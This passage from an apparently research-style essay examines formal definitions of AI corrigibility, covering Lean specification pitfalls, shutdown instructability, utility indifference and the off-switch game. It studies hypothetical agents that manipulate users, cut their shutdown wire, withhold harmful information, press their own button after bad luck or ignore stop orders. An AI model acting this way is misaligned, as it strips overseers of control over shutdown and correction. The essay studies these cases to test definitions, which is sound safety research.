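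The folder has no uniqueness theorem for the remaining ingredients. For the space of measures, the team proved that their construction, which assembles the space from finite pieces, is isomorphic to one more familiar in analysis, which starts from continuous linear maps on functions. For $p$-Banach spaces, they proved the expected rules about length and gave an explicit example, the space of sequences $(a_i)$ for which $\sum_i |a_i|^p$ is finite.

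The examples are far quicker to read than the several thousand definitions the final theorem depends on. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe the reasoning as inference to the best explanation. They compare it to the saying that something which looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. The lemmas must use other definitions, such as "isomorphic", and a mistake in one of those could make a lemma worthless. But people have had more opportunities to notice mistakes in a definition that many projects use in many theorems than in a new one.

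### Writing the lemmas before the definition

People who write sanity lemmas after a definition are likely to think of the ones it satisfies. Commelin and Topaz recommend writing the specification first. Lean's keyword `sorry` stands in for any missing definition or proof. In their example, the author declares Ext with `sorry` as its content, then states that it must start with Hom and have connecting maps that fit together correctly. Collaborators can use these statements immediately, and they can't rely on details of the definition because there are none yet. Somebody later replaces each `sorry` with a real construction or proof.

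During the project, the team changed Ext to apply to sequences of objects, called complexes, as well as to single objects. Commelin and Topaz explain that results that rely only on the specification should still hold after such a change, and that Lean identifies the results that break.

A specification for corrigibility could begin like this, with `Agent`, `CutsWire` and `Useful` defined elsewhere:

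```lean
def Corrigible (a : Agent) : Prop := sorry

theorem keeps_wire (a : Agent) : Corrigible a → ¬ CutsWire a := sorry

theorem some_useful : ∃ a : Agent, Corrigible a ∧ Useful a := sorry
```

This resembles adding axioms about an undefined word, except that the author must eventually produce a definition and prove both theorems from it. If the requirements contradict each other, no such definition exists.

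### A harmful policy that counts as beneficial

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it can observe. Suppose we call a policy beneficial if its expected utility is at least 0. In Lean, let `P` be the probability distribution over outcomes that results from the policy, and let `u` give the utility of each outcome:

```lean
open MeasureTheory

def Beneficial {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]
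    (P : Measure Ω) (u : Ω → ℝ) : Prop :=
  0 ≤ ∫ ω, u ω ∂P
```

The integral is how Mathlib expresses an expectation, as the Lean community's *Basic probability in Mathlib* explains. The definition correctly accepts a policy that always yields a utility of 1 and rejects one that always yields −1.

Now add an expectation. However good a policy is, it should stop being beneficial if we subtract a large enough constant from the utility of every outcome:

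```lean
theorem can_fail {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]
    (P : Measure Ω) [IsProbabilityMeasure P] (u : Ω → ℝ) :
    ∃ c : ℝ, ¬ Beneficial P (fun ω => u ω - c) := sorry
```

Subtracting $c$ from every outcome should lower the expected utility by $c$, so a $c$ that exceeds the expected utility by 1 would bring it down to −1. The theorem for this step, `integral_sub` in Mathlib's *Bochner integral*, requires both functions to be integrable. According to Mathlib's *Integrable functions*, this means that each function is measurable and its absolute value has a finite integral. The constant is integrable here, but nothing in the statement guarantees that `u` is, so the proof gets stuck.

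It gets stuck because the lemma is false. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, Mathlib often supplies a default, which its users call a junk value. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, describe this as a common design pattern that makes definitions easier to use. For instance, Mathlib sets the inverse of 0 to 0. It also sets the integral of every non-integrable function to 0, which its theorem `integral_undef` states. Since 0 is at least 0, any policy with a non-integrable utility is beneficial:

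```lean
theorem passes_by_default {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]
    (P : Measure Ω) (u : Ω → ℝ) (h : ¬ Integrable u P) :
    Beneficial P u :=
  (integral_undef h).ge
```

To see how bad such a policy can be, let outcome $n$ have probability $2^{-n}$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and let the policy lose $2^n$ in outcome $n$. Every outcome is a loss, and the expected utility would be

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n}\,(-2^n) = -1 - 1 - 1 - \cdots,$$

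which has no finite value. Mathlib's value for the integral is 0, so the policy passes. Subtracting a constant changes nothing, because the new utility is not integrable either. If it were, adding the constant back would make the original integrable. A policy with utility $(-2)^n$, which alternates between losses and gains, has an expected utility that is undefined even if we allow infinite values, and it passes too.

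These policies would have failed if the definition had required an expected utility of at least 1. The same default affects totals over time. The Lean community's *Integration and Measure Theory* notes that a non-zero constant has integral 0 over a set of infinite size. An agent that does one unit of harm per second forever would therefore have a total utility of 0. The instructions for checking formal statements in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a paper on an AI prover, include looking for missing assumptions that integrals and infinite sums exist.

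The obvious repair is to require `Integrable u P` in the definition, which makes `can_fail` true. But the repaired definition violates another reasonable expectation, that a beneficial policy should remain beneficial if it is changed to do at least as well in every outcome. With the same probabilities as before, a policy that yields 0 in every outcome passes the repaired definition. A policy that gains $2^n$ in outcome $n$ does better in every outcome but fails, because its utility is not integrable.

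No further repair can satisfy both lemmas if the definition also agrees with ordinary expected utility whenever utilities are bounded. Take the policy that gains $2^n$ and subtract any constant $c$. Now cap the gains at $2^k$ before subtracting. Outcomes 1 to $k$ contribute 1 each to the expected gain, and the rest contribute 1 between them, so the capped policy has expected utility

$$k + 1 - c,$$

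which is at least 0 once $k \ge c - 1$. The capped policy is then beneficial, so the uncapped one, which does at least as well in every outcome, must be beneficial too. Since this works for every $c$, no constant makes the policy fail, which contradicts `can_fail`.

So here the expectations have to change. We could apply `can_fail` only to policies with finite expected utility, or allow only bounded utilities from the start. Either way, the policy that loses in every outcome should not count as beneficial.

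### Conditioning on something that never happens

Conditional probabilities have a similar trap. Mathlib's *Conditional Probability* defines the probability of $t$ given $s$ as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of $s$. If $s$ has probability 0, the result is the zero measure, under which even an event that always happens has probability 0.

Two natural ways to say that an agent obeys its shutdown button then come apart:

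$$P(\text{disobeys} \mid \text{press}) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{press}) = 1.$$

The two equations are equivalent as long as a press is possible. An agent that makes a press impossible by cutting the wire satisfies the left equation but not the right one. An author who tries to prove them equivalent will find that the proof needs the probability of a press to be greater than 0, and will have to decide how the definition should apply to an agent that has made it 0.

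The convention also matters for definitions of agency. Suppose we call an agent rational if its action has an expected utility at least as high as that of every alternative, where each action's expected utility is conditional on the agent taking that action. Now suppose an agent is certain to take an action worth 1, although another action would be worth 100. The other action has probability 0, so its conditional expected utility in Lean is 0, and the agent counts as rational. This problem is relevant to embedded agents, because an agent that can predict its own choice may give every other action probability 0.

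### Rival definitions

Ext and the reals each have a characterization, a list of properties that only one object has, up to isomorphism. For anyone who accepts it, such a list rules out all rival definitions at once, as Convention T does for truth. Nobody has a characterization of corrigibility. Carey and Everitt's propositions about shutdown instructability can serve as sanity lemmas for that definition, but they don't rule out other definitions.

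Without a characterization, a finite list of lemmas is usually consistent with many definitions. Suppose a model has 20 distinguishable agents and the lemmas determine whether 12 of them are corrigible. Each of the other eight can be classified as corrigible or not, so $2^8 = 256$ definitions satisfy the lemmas. General lemmas, such as "no corrigible agent deceives its programmers", reduce the number, but this one depends on a definition of deception, which needs lemmas of its own.

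Software verification gives some idea of how easily people overestimate such lists. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) studied specifications written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, weak if it allows several outputs for some input, vacuous if it permits no inputs, and infeasible if some permitted input has no allowed output. To show that a specification is weak, they produce a second program that also satisfies it and an input for which the two programs give different outputs.

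In one example from Silva and colleagues, a program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, it returns 462. The specification requires only that the answer be at least 0, so a program that always returns 0 also satisfies it, yet the benchmark had labeled it strong. Of the 3,910 specifications they examined, 3,323 were weak. In a set of 218 that people had labeled by hand, 20 labels were wrong, and 19 of those were for weak specifications labeled strong.

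Different definitions can satisfy the same list of lemmas, just as different programs can satisfy the same specification, and whoever wrote the list may not notice. A weak specification is not always a mistake, because some tasks have several acceptable answers, and a good definition of corrigibility should allow agents to behave in many different ways.

We can also find rival definitions by borrowing mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program and checks whether the altered version still satisfies the specification. In *MutDafny* (2025), specifications rejected 82% of altered programs on average, but even one that survives can be enough to reveal a weakness. The paper analyzed 284 survivors, of which 77 pointed to weaknesses, 157 were equivalent to the original program, and 50 were inconclusive. Someone with a definition of corrigibility could delete the clause about successor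 agents and check whether the proofs of all the sanity lemmas still work. If they do, the list needs a lemma about successors. This method finds gaps only around clauses that somebody has already written. It would miss a form of manipulation that nobody has thought of, because neither the definition nor the lemmas would cover it.

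## A worked case: shutdown instructability against the four clauses of corrigibility

Shutdown instructability, the most carefully examined definition of corrigibility, also falls short on manipulation. Carey and Everitt proved several theorems about it and compared it with the four clauses of Soares and colleagues: accept correction and shutdown, don't manipulate, keep safety measures working, and keep successors correctable. This is the fullest published comparison of a formal definition of corrigibility with the informal notion, and they point out several gaps themselves. We find others when we apply the definition to small cases.

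### The shutdown problem

The definition concerns one encounter between an AI system and a human, which has five parts:

- $D_1$ is the AI's first decision, which may influence the human.
- $H$ is the human's request. $H=0$ is a request to shut down, and $H=1$ means there is no such request.
- $D_2$ is the AI's second decision, such as whether to obey.
- $S$ records whether the AI and any subagents have shut down, with $S=0$ for shutdown.
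- $U$ is the human's utility, where 0 is neutral.

Each part can influence the later ones, and the AI's policy $\pi$ fixes both decisions. Because $D_2$ and $S$ are separate, the model can represent an AI that tries to shut down and fails, for instance because it has built subagents that ignore it. Every variable has finitely many values, so expected utilities always exist, and no policy can pass by default in the way the previous section described. A longer interaction is modeled as a series of these encounters, in which $D_2$ is the current decision and $D_1$ stands for all the earlier ones.

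Carey and Everitt use the example of a future chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking. The user either values the conversation ($L=1$) or would be better off without it ($L=0$), with equal probability. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user. Without manipulation, the request matches the user's values, so $H=L$. Manipulation reverses the request, so $H=1-L$. The chatbot then sees the request and chooses whether to go on. The user's utility is

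$$U = S\,(2L-1),$$

which is 1 for a conversation the user values, −1 for one they don't, and 0 after a shutdown.

### Three conditions

A policy is obedient if

$$P^\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

The expression $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ means that we set the request to "shut down" ourselves, whatever the human would have asked for, and leave the rest of the model alone. A weaker condition, obedience on distribution, is

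$$P^\pi(S\neq 0,\ H=0) = 0.$$

The weaker condition requires only that the AI shut down whenever the human asks. An AI can satisfy it by making sure nobody ever asks, just as an agent that has cut the wire to its shutdown button never disobeys a press. The stronger condition avoids this problem because it concerns what would happen if a request came.

The second condition is about the human. Let $i$ stand for whatever the request depends on, which for the chatbot's user is their own values and whether the chatbot has manipulated them. Let $U_{S=0}$ be the utility the human would get if the AI shut down at that point. The human is vigilant if

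$$E^\pi[U \mid i] < E^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid i] \implies H=0.$$

Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever the AI's policy would leave them worse off than a shutdown would. They may also request it unnecessarily. The policy must ensure vigilance with probability 1.

The third condition, caution, is

$$E^\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

The caution condition stops the AI from making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI arranges things so that the human loses 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 100 if it is shut down. A vigilant human then has no reason to ask for shutdown, so the AI can be perfectly obedient, and only caution rules this case out. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent can always be shut down without disutility, but their formula is weaker than that. It takes an average, so an AI whose shutdown would be disastrous in one case out of ten can pass if the other nine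 make up for it.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets all three conditions, and weakly so if it is obedient only on distribution. The chatbot has eight possible policies, and all of them are cautious because a shutdown is always worth 0:

| Chatbot's policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Doesn't manipulate, does the opposite | No | Yes | −1/2 |
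| Doesn't manipulate, always shuts down | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Doesn't manipulate, never shuts down | No | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulates, obeys | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, always shuts down | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulates, never shuts down | No | No | 0 |

Three of the eight are shutdown instructable, including one that manipulates the user.

### The theorems as sanity lemmas

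Proposition 6 says that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that $E^\pi[U] \geq 0$. Suppose that in some case $i$ the policy left the human worse off than a shutdown would. A vigilant human would then request shutdown and an obedient AI would comply, so the outcome would be the same as after a shutdown, not worse. Hence there is no such case. Averaging over all the cases, and using caution at the end, gives

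$$E^\pi[U] \;\geq\; E^\pi[U_{S=0}] \;\geq\; 0.$$

The next two results involve a rival notion. Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical, so Carey and Everitt also consider AI systems that work out for themselves when to stop. A policy is shutdown aligned if, in every case $i$ that can occur,

$$E^\pi[U \mid i] < E^\pi[U_{S=0} \mid i] \implies P^\pi(S=0 \mid i)=1.$$

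The left side is the same as for vigilance, but the right side requires the AI to shut down, whether or not anyone asks. By Proposition 9, every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the converse is false. The chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they request is shutdown aligned, because the two reversals cancel out. It shuts down exactly when the user is better off without it, and it has the same expected utility as the honest, obedient chatbot.

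Most people would still say that this user has lost control, and non-obstruction makes that judgment precise. Alex Turner's idea is that the AI should still serve people if they change their minds. Turner suggested that this is the underlying reason to want corrigibility, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to get it. Formally, a policy weakly outperforms shutdown if $E^\pi[U] \geq E^\pi[U_{S=0}]$. The policy is non-obstructive for a set of changes in the human's values, and matching changes in their requests, if it weakly outperforms shutdown after every such change.

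Shutdown alignment does not ensure non-obstruction (Proposition 15). Suppose the chatbot's user comes to care only about being obeyed, with a utility of 1 if the chatbot does as they ask and −1 if it doesn't. The manipulative chatbot always does the opposite, so the user's expected utility is −1. If it had always shut down, it would have complied by accident half the time, and the user's expected utility would have been 0. The chatbot is obstructive because it leaves the user worse off than shutting down would have.

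Theorem 14 shows that a policy meets the first two conditions, being obedient and ensuring vigilance, if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance, meaning changes that never turn a vigilant human into a non-vigilant one. A policy with both properties keeps them after any such change, so by the argument for Proposition 6 it still does at least as well as shutdown. Conversely, if the AI might disobey a request in some situation, the policy does worse than shutdown for a human who makes that request and for whom disobedience there is bad enough. A similar change in values shows that a policy that leaves the human non-vigilant is also obstructive. Non-obstruction does not require caution, so even an AI that has made itself indispensable can be non-obstructive.

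### Testing the inequality

An AI that always shuts down, regardless of what anyone says, is obedient. Its outcome is always that of a shutdown, so $U$ and $U_{S=0}$ are equal, the strict inequality in the definition of vigilance never holds, and the human counts as vigilant no matter what they do. Theorem 14 then implies that this AI is non-obstructive. That is correct only if "outperforms shutdown" allows equality, because the AI exactly matches shutdown under any values. With a strict inequality, the AI would be obstructive and the theorem would be false.

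Definition 11 in the published paper uses $\geq$, and so does *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the paper. The test is still worth running on any Lean version, because a person could overlook the word "weakly", or PDF text-extraction software could misread $\geq$ as $>$, and Lean would accept the altered definition.

Checking the results by hand also turns up two slips. The proof of Theorem 14 ends by giving the probability that an obedient AI shuts down on request as 0, when it should be 1. For Proposition 15, the paper gives the changed utility function as $h$, the value of the request, which would make the expected utility 1/2. Scoring obedience as 1 and disobedience as −1 gives the paper's stated values. Neither slip affects the results, but Lean would have rejected both steps, and both slips reappear in Carey's thesis.

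### A manipulated user can count as vigilant

The table lists the user as vigilant even when the chatbot manipulates them into reversing their request and then does the opposite of what they ask. This is because the definition of vigilance compares shutdown with the AI's actual policy. The chatbot always ends up doing what is best for the user, so the user never needs to request shutdown and therefore cannot fail to request it when needed.

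The same reasoning shows that every shutdown aligned policy ensures vigilance. Suppose an aligned policy left the human worse off than a shutdown in some case. By alignment, the AI would certainly shut down in that case, so the two outcomes would be the same, a contradiction. Shutdown instructability is therefore equivalent to obedience, shutdown alignment and caution together. The definition of vigilance doesn't require the human to pay any attention if the AI's policy gives no cause for shutdown, although the word suggests an alert human.

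This matters for Theorem 10, which lists four conditions under which a shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable. One is uncertainty about the human's values. If the human might request shutdown or might not be vigilant, there must be some chance that $E[U \mid i] < E[U_{S=0} \mid i]$, whatever the AI observes. If these expectations refer to the AI's actual policy, as they do in the definition of vigilance, that chance is zero for every aligned policy, so even the honest, obedient chatbot doesn't meet the condition. The theorem then covers only policies under which nobody ever requests shutdown, and those are automatically obedient on distribution.

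A natural repair would be to compare shutting the AI down with leaving it on, $U_{S=1}$, instead of with its actual policy. None of the four manipulative chatbots would then ensure vigilance, as most readers would expect, but Proposition 6 would fail. Suppose a task is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the human, and only the AI can tell which. Leaving the AI on is worth 1 on average, so the human need not request shutdown. A perverse AI could shut itself down whenever the task is worth 3 and carry on whenever it is worth −1. If it obeyed any shutdown request, it would meet all three conditions, yet its expected utility would be −1/2. The original definition excludes this AI because it uses the AI's actual policy. This is a reason to keep the less natural definition of vigilance if one wants Proposition 6 to hold.

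### The four clauses

Obedience covers only the part of the first clause about turning the agent off. The model doesn't represent alteration, though Carey and Everitt argue that a system is unlikely to resist further correction once it has shut down. Their argument is reasonable when the programmers shut the system down before changing it. It doesn't cover a system that shuts down on request but undoes the programmers' changes while it is running.

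Obedience also covers part of the third clause, since a request cannot reliably lead to shutdown if the shutdown mechanism is broken. It is stricter than the clause in that the clause also accepts an agent that only reports a breakage, but weaker in that it does not cover safety measures other than shutdown, such as activity logs.

The definition addresses the fourth clause through $S$, which equals 0 only when all subagents have shut down too. The subagents have to stop on request, but they don't have to be corrigible in other ways. Whoever builds the model must also decide what counts as a subagent and what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off one that has outsourced its work to other agents may achieve nothing.

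Shutdown instructability matches the second clause, on manipulation and deception, least well. Carey and Everitt concede that a shutdown instructable agent can still manipulate people about things other than shutdown, provided it does enough good to compensate. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power. The agent could even manipulate the human into being vigilant.

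They also concede that the clause concerns intentions, since it forbids the agent to *attempt* to manipulate, whereas their definition concerns behavior and its consequences. An agent that tells a lie nobody believes can still be shutdown instructable, even though it has attempted to deceive, while one that misinforms its user through an honest mistake may leave the user non-vigilant without attempting anything. A behavioral definition has the advantage that people can test it without access to the agent's internals.

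They go too far in claiming that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. Take the task worth 3 or −1 again, and suppose the AI can tell the human which it is. If it does, the human stops it in the bad case, and the expected utility is 3/2. If it stays silent, the human knows only that the task is worth 1 on average, which is better than the 0 from stopping, so a human who lets it continue counts as vigilant. The silent AI obeys any request, and shutting it down does no harm, so it is shutdown instructable. But half the time it does harm that the human would have prevented if it had spoken.

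The definition as a whole has another gap, because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, which nobody can write down. Carey and Everitt note that anyone who could would have much less need for instructions, because they could build an AI that maximizes that function directly. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people when an AI's utility function is wrong. This dependence is a serious problem for the algorithm they propose, which takes vigilance and caution as constraints. It is less serious for a definition, which can refer to things that nobody can measure, but it makes the definition harder to check against examples. Two people who agree about everything the chatbot does may disagree about whether it is shutdown instructable because they disagree about what is good for the user.

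### Neither half of a squeeze

The silent AI shows that shutdown instructability cannot serve as the sufficient condition in a squeezing argument for corrigibility.

Shutdown instructability is not necessary for corrigibility either. Suppose an AI obeys every request and explains its plan honestly and clearly, including the likely harm, but a careless user lets it go ahead. The AI seems perfectly corrigible, but it is not shutdown instructable because the user is not vigilant. Carey and Everitt accept this consequence, since they describe the property as one that an agent has jointly with a particular human. The caution requirement causes a similar problem. An AI running a hospital's ventilators may be entirely willing to stop, yet fail this requirement because stopping it could kill patients.

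Obedience alone is a better candidate for the necessary condition, with an exception for breakages that the AI reports but cannot repair. The squeeze would then need a proof that every obedient AI also meets the sufficient condition. The chatbot that manipulates its user and then obeys is a counterexample, because any reasonable sufficient condition would exclude it.

The definition better matches a narrower notion, human control over shutdown. Theorem 14 shows that describing this control in terms of obeying requests is equivalent to describing it in terms of people changing their minds. This resembles the agreement between definitions of computability, but it is weaker evidence because the theorem considers only changes in values that preserve vigilance. Both descriptions therefore rely on the definition of vigilance, so a mistake in it would affect both.

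### Two other definitions

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects to the reliance on human utility and instead specifies what the agent should maximize. In each round of Nayebi's game, the agent can act, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. It maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, called utility heads:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
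2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the predicted chance that the off-switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets 1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
5. **Task.** It gets the ordinary reward for its work.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. A multi-round version also requires every agent that the first agent creates to meet the same safety requirements.

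Two of the heads fit the informal notion poorly. The silent AI would get full marks for truthfulness because it has told no lies. And the switch-access score is

$$-\left|\,E_{b}[u] - E_{b'}[u]\,\right|,$$

where $u$ is 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ and $b'$ are the agent's beliefs before and after its move. The absolute value treats both directions alike, so an agent that repairs a broken switch loses as much as one that breaks a working switch. The third clause of corrigibility calls for exactly such repairs.

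Nayebi also proves that corrigibility, defined as meeting the heads' target requirements, neither implies nor follows from benefit to the human. The five heads lead to benefit if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, and the proof uses Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6. Treating vigilance as an assumption about the human seems closer to the informal notion of corrigibility than making it a duty of the agent, since a corrigible AI can do harm if someone gives it bad instructions.

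Hudson's formal test for corrigible goals compares two lists of an AI's best actions in each state. The first list gives the best actions for an AI with a given goal. The second gives the best actions if, in some of those states, signals sent through the proper channels could no longer change the goal. The goal is corrigible if the two lists are always the same, so that the prospect of an update never affects what the AI does.

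Hudson's method for making a goal corrigible is to let the AI reject updates at no cost, then reward each action according to what it would have been worth with updates rejected, plus a bonus $\delta$ for accepting them. Suppose that, with updates rejected, doing the task is worth 10 and unplugging the off-switch first is worth 9. With $\delta = 2$, the rewards are:

| | Rejects updates | Accepts updates |
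|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 10 | 12 |
| Unplugs the switch first | 9 | 11 |

The AI does best by leaving the switch alone and accepting updates. In one of Hudson's gridworld experiments, two environments had a shutdown signal that arrived with 90% probability. Agents trained this way accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one environment and 92% in the other, while agents trained in other ways accepted it in fewer than 10%. This is evidence that an AI can learn such a goal, but not that the definition covers the other clauses. Hudson says the method addresses only the first of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, and that meeting the other two depends on the choice of the original goal.

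The three definitions compare with the informal clauses as follows:

| Clause | Shutdown instructability | Five utility heads | Corrigible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts alteration and shutdown | Shutdown only | Shutdown only | Both, through proper channels |
| Doesn't manipulate or deceive | Only when the human would otherwise fail to request a needed shutdown | Excludes false statements only | Removes the incentive only where manipulation serves to avoid updates and has a cost |
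| Repairs safety measures or reports breakages | Shutdown mechanism only | No, and penalizes repairing the switch | No, but removes the incentive to pay to disable them |
| Creates only corrigible successors | They must stop on request | Yes, in the version with many rounds | Yes, in an extended version |

None of the three excludes the silent AI. Hudson notes that the method does not strictly discourage the AI from preventing updates when doing so has no downside for it, and keeping quiet often has none.

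The last row also depends on a definition of agency. Nayebi's game has a special action for creating an agent, and Hudson's extended version assumes a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. In a real system, somebody would have to decide which actions belong on that list. Hudson writes that this will take further research on the boundaries of agents.

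## Known examples and counterexamples for corrigibility

In a known case, people agree on whether a system is corrigible in the informal sense before anyone applies the formal definition to it. Cases are most useful as tests when the verdicts are settled first, because people who have just read an elegant definition are tempted to adjust their verdicts to fit it. One concrete case, the silent AI, revealed a gap that none of the theorems about shutdown instructability had revealed. This AI obeys every request but withholds what the human needs to know.

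Obvious cases, such as a robot that kills its programmers to stay on, rarely distinguish one definition from another. Near misses, which meet all but one of the requirements for corrigibility, do this better. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend a design whose goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would stop as soon as someone pressed its shutdown button, so it meets any definition that requires only obedience. But Soares and colleagues pointed out that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious and that the design is promising for safety, but it could be promising for safety without being corrigible.

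If a definition yields a score, we can also look for the system with the highest score and ask whether anyone would call it corrigible. An optimizer would search for the same system whether or not it was corrigible.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives are uncertain and a person ready to blow it up at the first hint of defection. The AI can respond by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed compensating the AI for whatever it would lose, so that it would be indifferent to being destroyed.

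Soares and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their button model, with $U_N$ as the agent's ordinary utility function and $a_1$ as its first action. After a press, the agent now scores the outcome by a shutdown function $U_S$ plus a correction, instead of getting a fixed payoff:

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

The correction adds the score the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down, so its expected score is the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent always prefers the action with the higher expected $U_N$ given no press, so it won't give up any of that to change the chance of a press. Two cases show that the agent can still interfere with its button despite this result.

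In one, the agent is about to write software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the project is worth 100, or 99 if the agent takes the trouble to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. After a press, $U_S$ is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep going. The agent's scores are:

| | No press | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | 99 | 0 + (99 − 0) = 99 |
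| Machines keep going | 100 | −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop, which violates the clause about successors. It would do this for any saving, however small, and a larger penalty would make no difference because the correction fully offsets it.

In the other case, the agent watches a coin toss that is worth 10 to it on heads and 0 on tails, so it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the coin is no more likely to land on heads. The theorem still holds, since the agent ranks actions by their expected utility given no press, and the arm raises that number by ensuring that the button is pressed after every bad outcome.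 An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might handle the coin case. They were less hopeful about the machinery case, because two of their requirements conflict there. An agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary maximizer until someone presses the button cannot use any resources to keep its successors stoppable. The machinery case therefore counts against the list of requirements as well as the formula.

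### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason to want a working off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give an agent such a reason. Their robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It has the same three options as the agent in Nayebi's later game: act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0.

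Take the task worth 3 or −1 again, but suppose that this time the human knows which it is and the robot doesn't. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 3/2, because a rational human stops the robot in the bad case. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{3}{2} - \max\{1, 0\} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

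With a fallible human, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the human's mistakes. Let $\beta$ measure how erratically the human chooses, and let the robot's belief about the action's value be a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, call an agent corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as the alternatives, and prove that this holds exactly when

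$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

When $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, a robot waits if it expects the action to be worth 0.4 and acts if it expects 0.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a machine is right not to wait for a human's decision. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car counts as incorrigible here, but few people would fault it, because a toddler is not one of its overseers. The off-switch game has only one human, who is both the overseer and the person with access to the switch.

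*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines a version of the game in which the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines one in which a player's move can give the other player information. The next two variants count more strongly against the idea that uncertainty leads to corrigibility.

### A sign error

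The theorem about rational humans assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's values are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In its example, a parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The AI has the correct formula with probability 90%. Otherwise, a programmer has made a sign error and the AI believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54.

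The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, since under its formula both possible values exceed 1. In 5% of cases the human loses 50, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected total is negative whatever instructions they give. A shutdown button doesn't help because the AI, though unsure about $\theta$, is certain of its formula and so has no reason to obey an order to stop.

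Carey then tried several repairs:

- **Hard-code obedience to the shutdown order.** The human's expected total rises to 0.9. If the AI can reach its goal by a route on which the button doesn't work, though, the faulty AI takes that route.
- **Add a large reward for shutting down.** The AI now shuts down even when its formula is correct, and the total is 0.
- **Pay the AI what it would have earned by continuing.** This is a simple form of utility indifference. The AI leaves the button alone if avoiding it has a trivial cost, and avoids it if doing so brings a trivial gain.

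The definition based on waiting correctly classifies the faulty AI as incorrigible. This case is a counterexample to the claim that uncertainty about human values is enough to make an AI corrigible. Soares and colleagues had anticipated this with an agent that is supposed to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. People want a shutdown button for cases in which the designers made a mistake, and a guarantee that assumes they made none is of little use in those cases.

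### An AI that knows something the human doesn't

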